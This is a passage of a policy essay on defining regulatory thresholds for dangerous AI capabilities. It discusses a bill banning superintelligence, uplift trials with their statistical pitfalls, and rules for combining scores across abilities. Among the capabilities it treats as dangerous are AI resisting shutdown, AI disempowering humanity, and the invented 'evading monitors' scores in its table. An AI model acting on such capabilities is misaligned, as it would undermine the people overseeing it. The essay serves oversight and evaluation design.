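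As summarized, the ban addresses one problem that affects the dispute over loss. It covers systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden abilities, so a developer couldn't escape it by leaving out the last stage of training. It is unclear whether months of reinforcement learning would count as an easy modification.

The ban also covers AI capable of disempowering humanity or overthrowing the government, whether or not it is better than people at most things. This part doesn't require comparing the AI with people because it refers to a consequence. But this capability is very hard to test for safely, and a regulator who waited for clear proof would act too late.

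Narrower abilities are easier to test, because a tester can check whether a model resists shutdown without first deciding whether it is smarter than a person. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, the bill would also prohibit systems with dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Casar names two more capabilities that the bill would halt, developing biochemical weapons and developing new AI in place of humans.

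In September, the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill little chance of passing. The bill's wording still matters because anyone drafting a later bill to ban "superintelligence" will have to solve the same problems.

### Thresholds based on uplift

The safety policies of leading AI companies often set thresholds for uplift, which compares people who have the AI with similar people who don't. This avoids the question of whether AI is better than people. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives as a typical example a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and use weapons of mass destruction.

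In the most direct test, beginners attempt a simulated version of the relevant steps, some with access to the model and some without, and testers compare their success rates. The comparison measures augmentation, so the result doesn't depend on whether the AI could complete the steps alone or whether an expert would do better.

Suppose access to a model raises beginners' success rate from 5% to 15%, and experts' from 60% to 70%. Both groups gain 10 percentage points, but the beginners' rate triples while the experts' rate grows by only a sixth. The beginners' gain would meet a threshold that requires the success rate to double, but the experts' gain would not. The size of each group also matters, since 1,000 beginners would have 100 more successes and 50 experts would have 5 more.

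Small trials can easily miss such a gain. With 50 beginners in each group, a rise in success rate from 5% to 15% has a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 22 percentage points, which includes no uplift. With 200 in each group, the interval is about 4 to 16 points. A company makes a serious mistake if it treats "no significant difference" in a small trial as evidence of safety.

The choice of tools for the comparison group can also hide a large gain. Suppose each new generation of AI raises the success rate by four points, from 5% without AI to 9%, 13% and then 17%. If the threshold is a gain of 10 points and testers compare each model with the previous one, no model crosses it. If they compare each model with no AI, the third one does. The first comparison measures what releasing one more model would add, while the second measures the total effect of AI.

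Full simulations are expensive, so the Frontier Model Forum describes two cheaper tests. The first compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on the relevant benchmarks, the developer can infer that it is also safe. This argument from dominance fails if the new model has a relevant ability that the benchmarks don't measure. For example, a new model with lower biology scores could still be more dangerous if it can guide someone through laboratory work and the older one can't.

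The other test looks for bottlenecks, meaning steps that experts think would stop a beginner. If a model can't help with an essential step, its strength at the others matters less. But a bottleneck for the model may not be one for its user, who can hire an expert or use another program. Testers therefore have to consider what help the user could get elsewhere.

Uplift, or how much an AI helps someone such as a beginner, is a poor guide to risk when the AI can cause the harm without a person, for example by breaking into a network unaided. The same assessments therefore also cover autonomous hacking and AI research, for which testers have to measure the AI alone.

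### An average, every ability or any ability

A rule that uses several measures needs a way to combine them. Suppose regulators had applied both a limit of 0.89 on loss and a limit of 140 on the index to the four OpenAI models. If crossing either limit were enough to stop a model, they would have stopped o1, o3 and GPT-4.5. If a model had to cross both, they would have stopped none, because GPT-4.5 crosses only the loss limit and the reasoning models, o1 and o3, cross only the index limit.

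A set of invented models shows the choice more fully. Each has a score from 0 to 100 on three abilities, and the limit is 60:

| | Hacking | Evading monitors | AI research | Average | Average reaches 60 | All reach 60 | Any reaches 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 95 | 40 | 30 | 55 | No | No | Yes |
| Model Q | 65 | 62 | 61 | 63 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model R | 90 | 85 | 20 | 65 | Yes | No | Yes |
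| Model S | 55 | 50 | 58 | 54 | No | No | No |

If all the scores reach the limit, the average does too, and if the average reaches it, at least one score does. A rule that stops a model only when every score reaches the limit therefore always stops the fewest models, and a rule that stops a model when any one score reaches it stops the most.

Which models a rule should stop depends on the harm. If hacking alone is enough to cause it, P, Q and R are all dangerous. A rule based on the average score misses P, which has the highest hacking score of the four, because its other scores are low. A rule that stops only models with all three abilities misses both P and R. If the harm needs all three abilities, only Q is dangerous. The average-score rule then stops R unnecessarily, and a rule that stops models with any one of the abilities unnecessarily stops both P and R.

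An average is defensible when abilities can replace each other, or when the aim is to slow general progress and the weights are well justified. But an average can hide a large difference in one ability. P and S have almost the same average, although P is far better at hacking.

Requiring every ability to pass its limit makes sense only when each one is essential and nobody else can supply what the model lacks. R scores 20 on AI research, but a team of R and a skilled researcher might have every ability the harm requires. This rule is also the easiest to evade, since a developer has to keep only one ability below its limit. For AI systems with uneven abilities, it takes effect later than the other rules, after most of the listed abilities have passed their limits.

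The any-ability rule suits cases where missing a dangerous model would be much worse than delaying a harmless one. Its main weakness is false alarms. If a model is really below the limit on all ten abilities, and each test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly putting it above, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The main weakness of the every-ability rule is missed models. If a model is really above all ten limits, and each test has an independent 10% chance of missing this, the rule catches the model only about 35% of the time.

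A second test can remove most of the false alarms. If an ability counts only when two independent tests both put it above the limit, the chance of a false alarm falls from 40% to about 2.5%. But if each test has a 10% miss rate, the chance of catching a model that really is above the limit on one ability also falls, from 90% to 81%.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, face a similar choice. They want to restrict the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, so they need a definition of such work that experts can apply consistently and companies can't easily evade. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. But they reject the simplest definition, which would count everything an AI company does, partly because it would leave no computing power for safety research.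 An any-ability rule with a long enough list would also restrict too much, since a list that included arithmetic would stop even a pocket calculator.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the rule's consequences. If crossing a limit only means two more weeks of testing, a company can tolerate many false alarms, and crossing the limit on any one ability should be enough to trigger the rule. If it means destroying the model or sending someone to prison, the law should require confirmed tests of the specific abilities needed to cause the harm, including any that a user could add.
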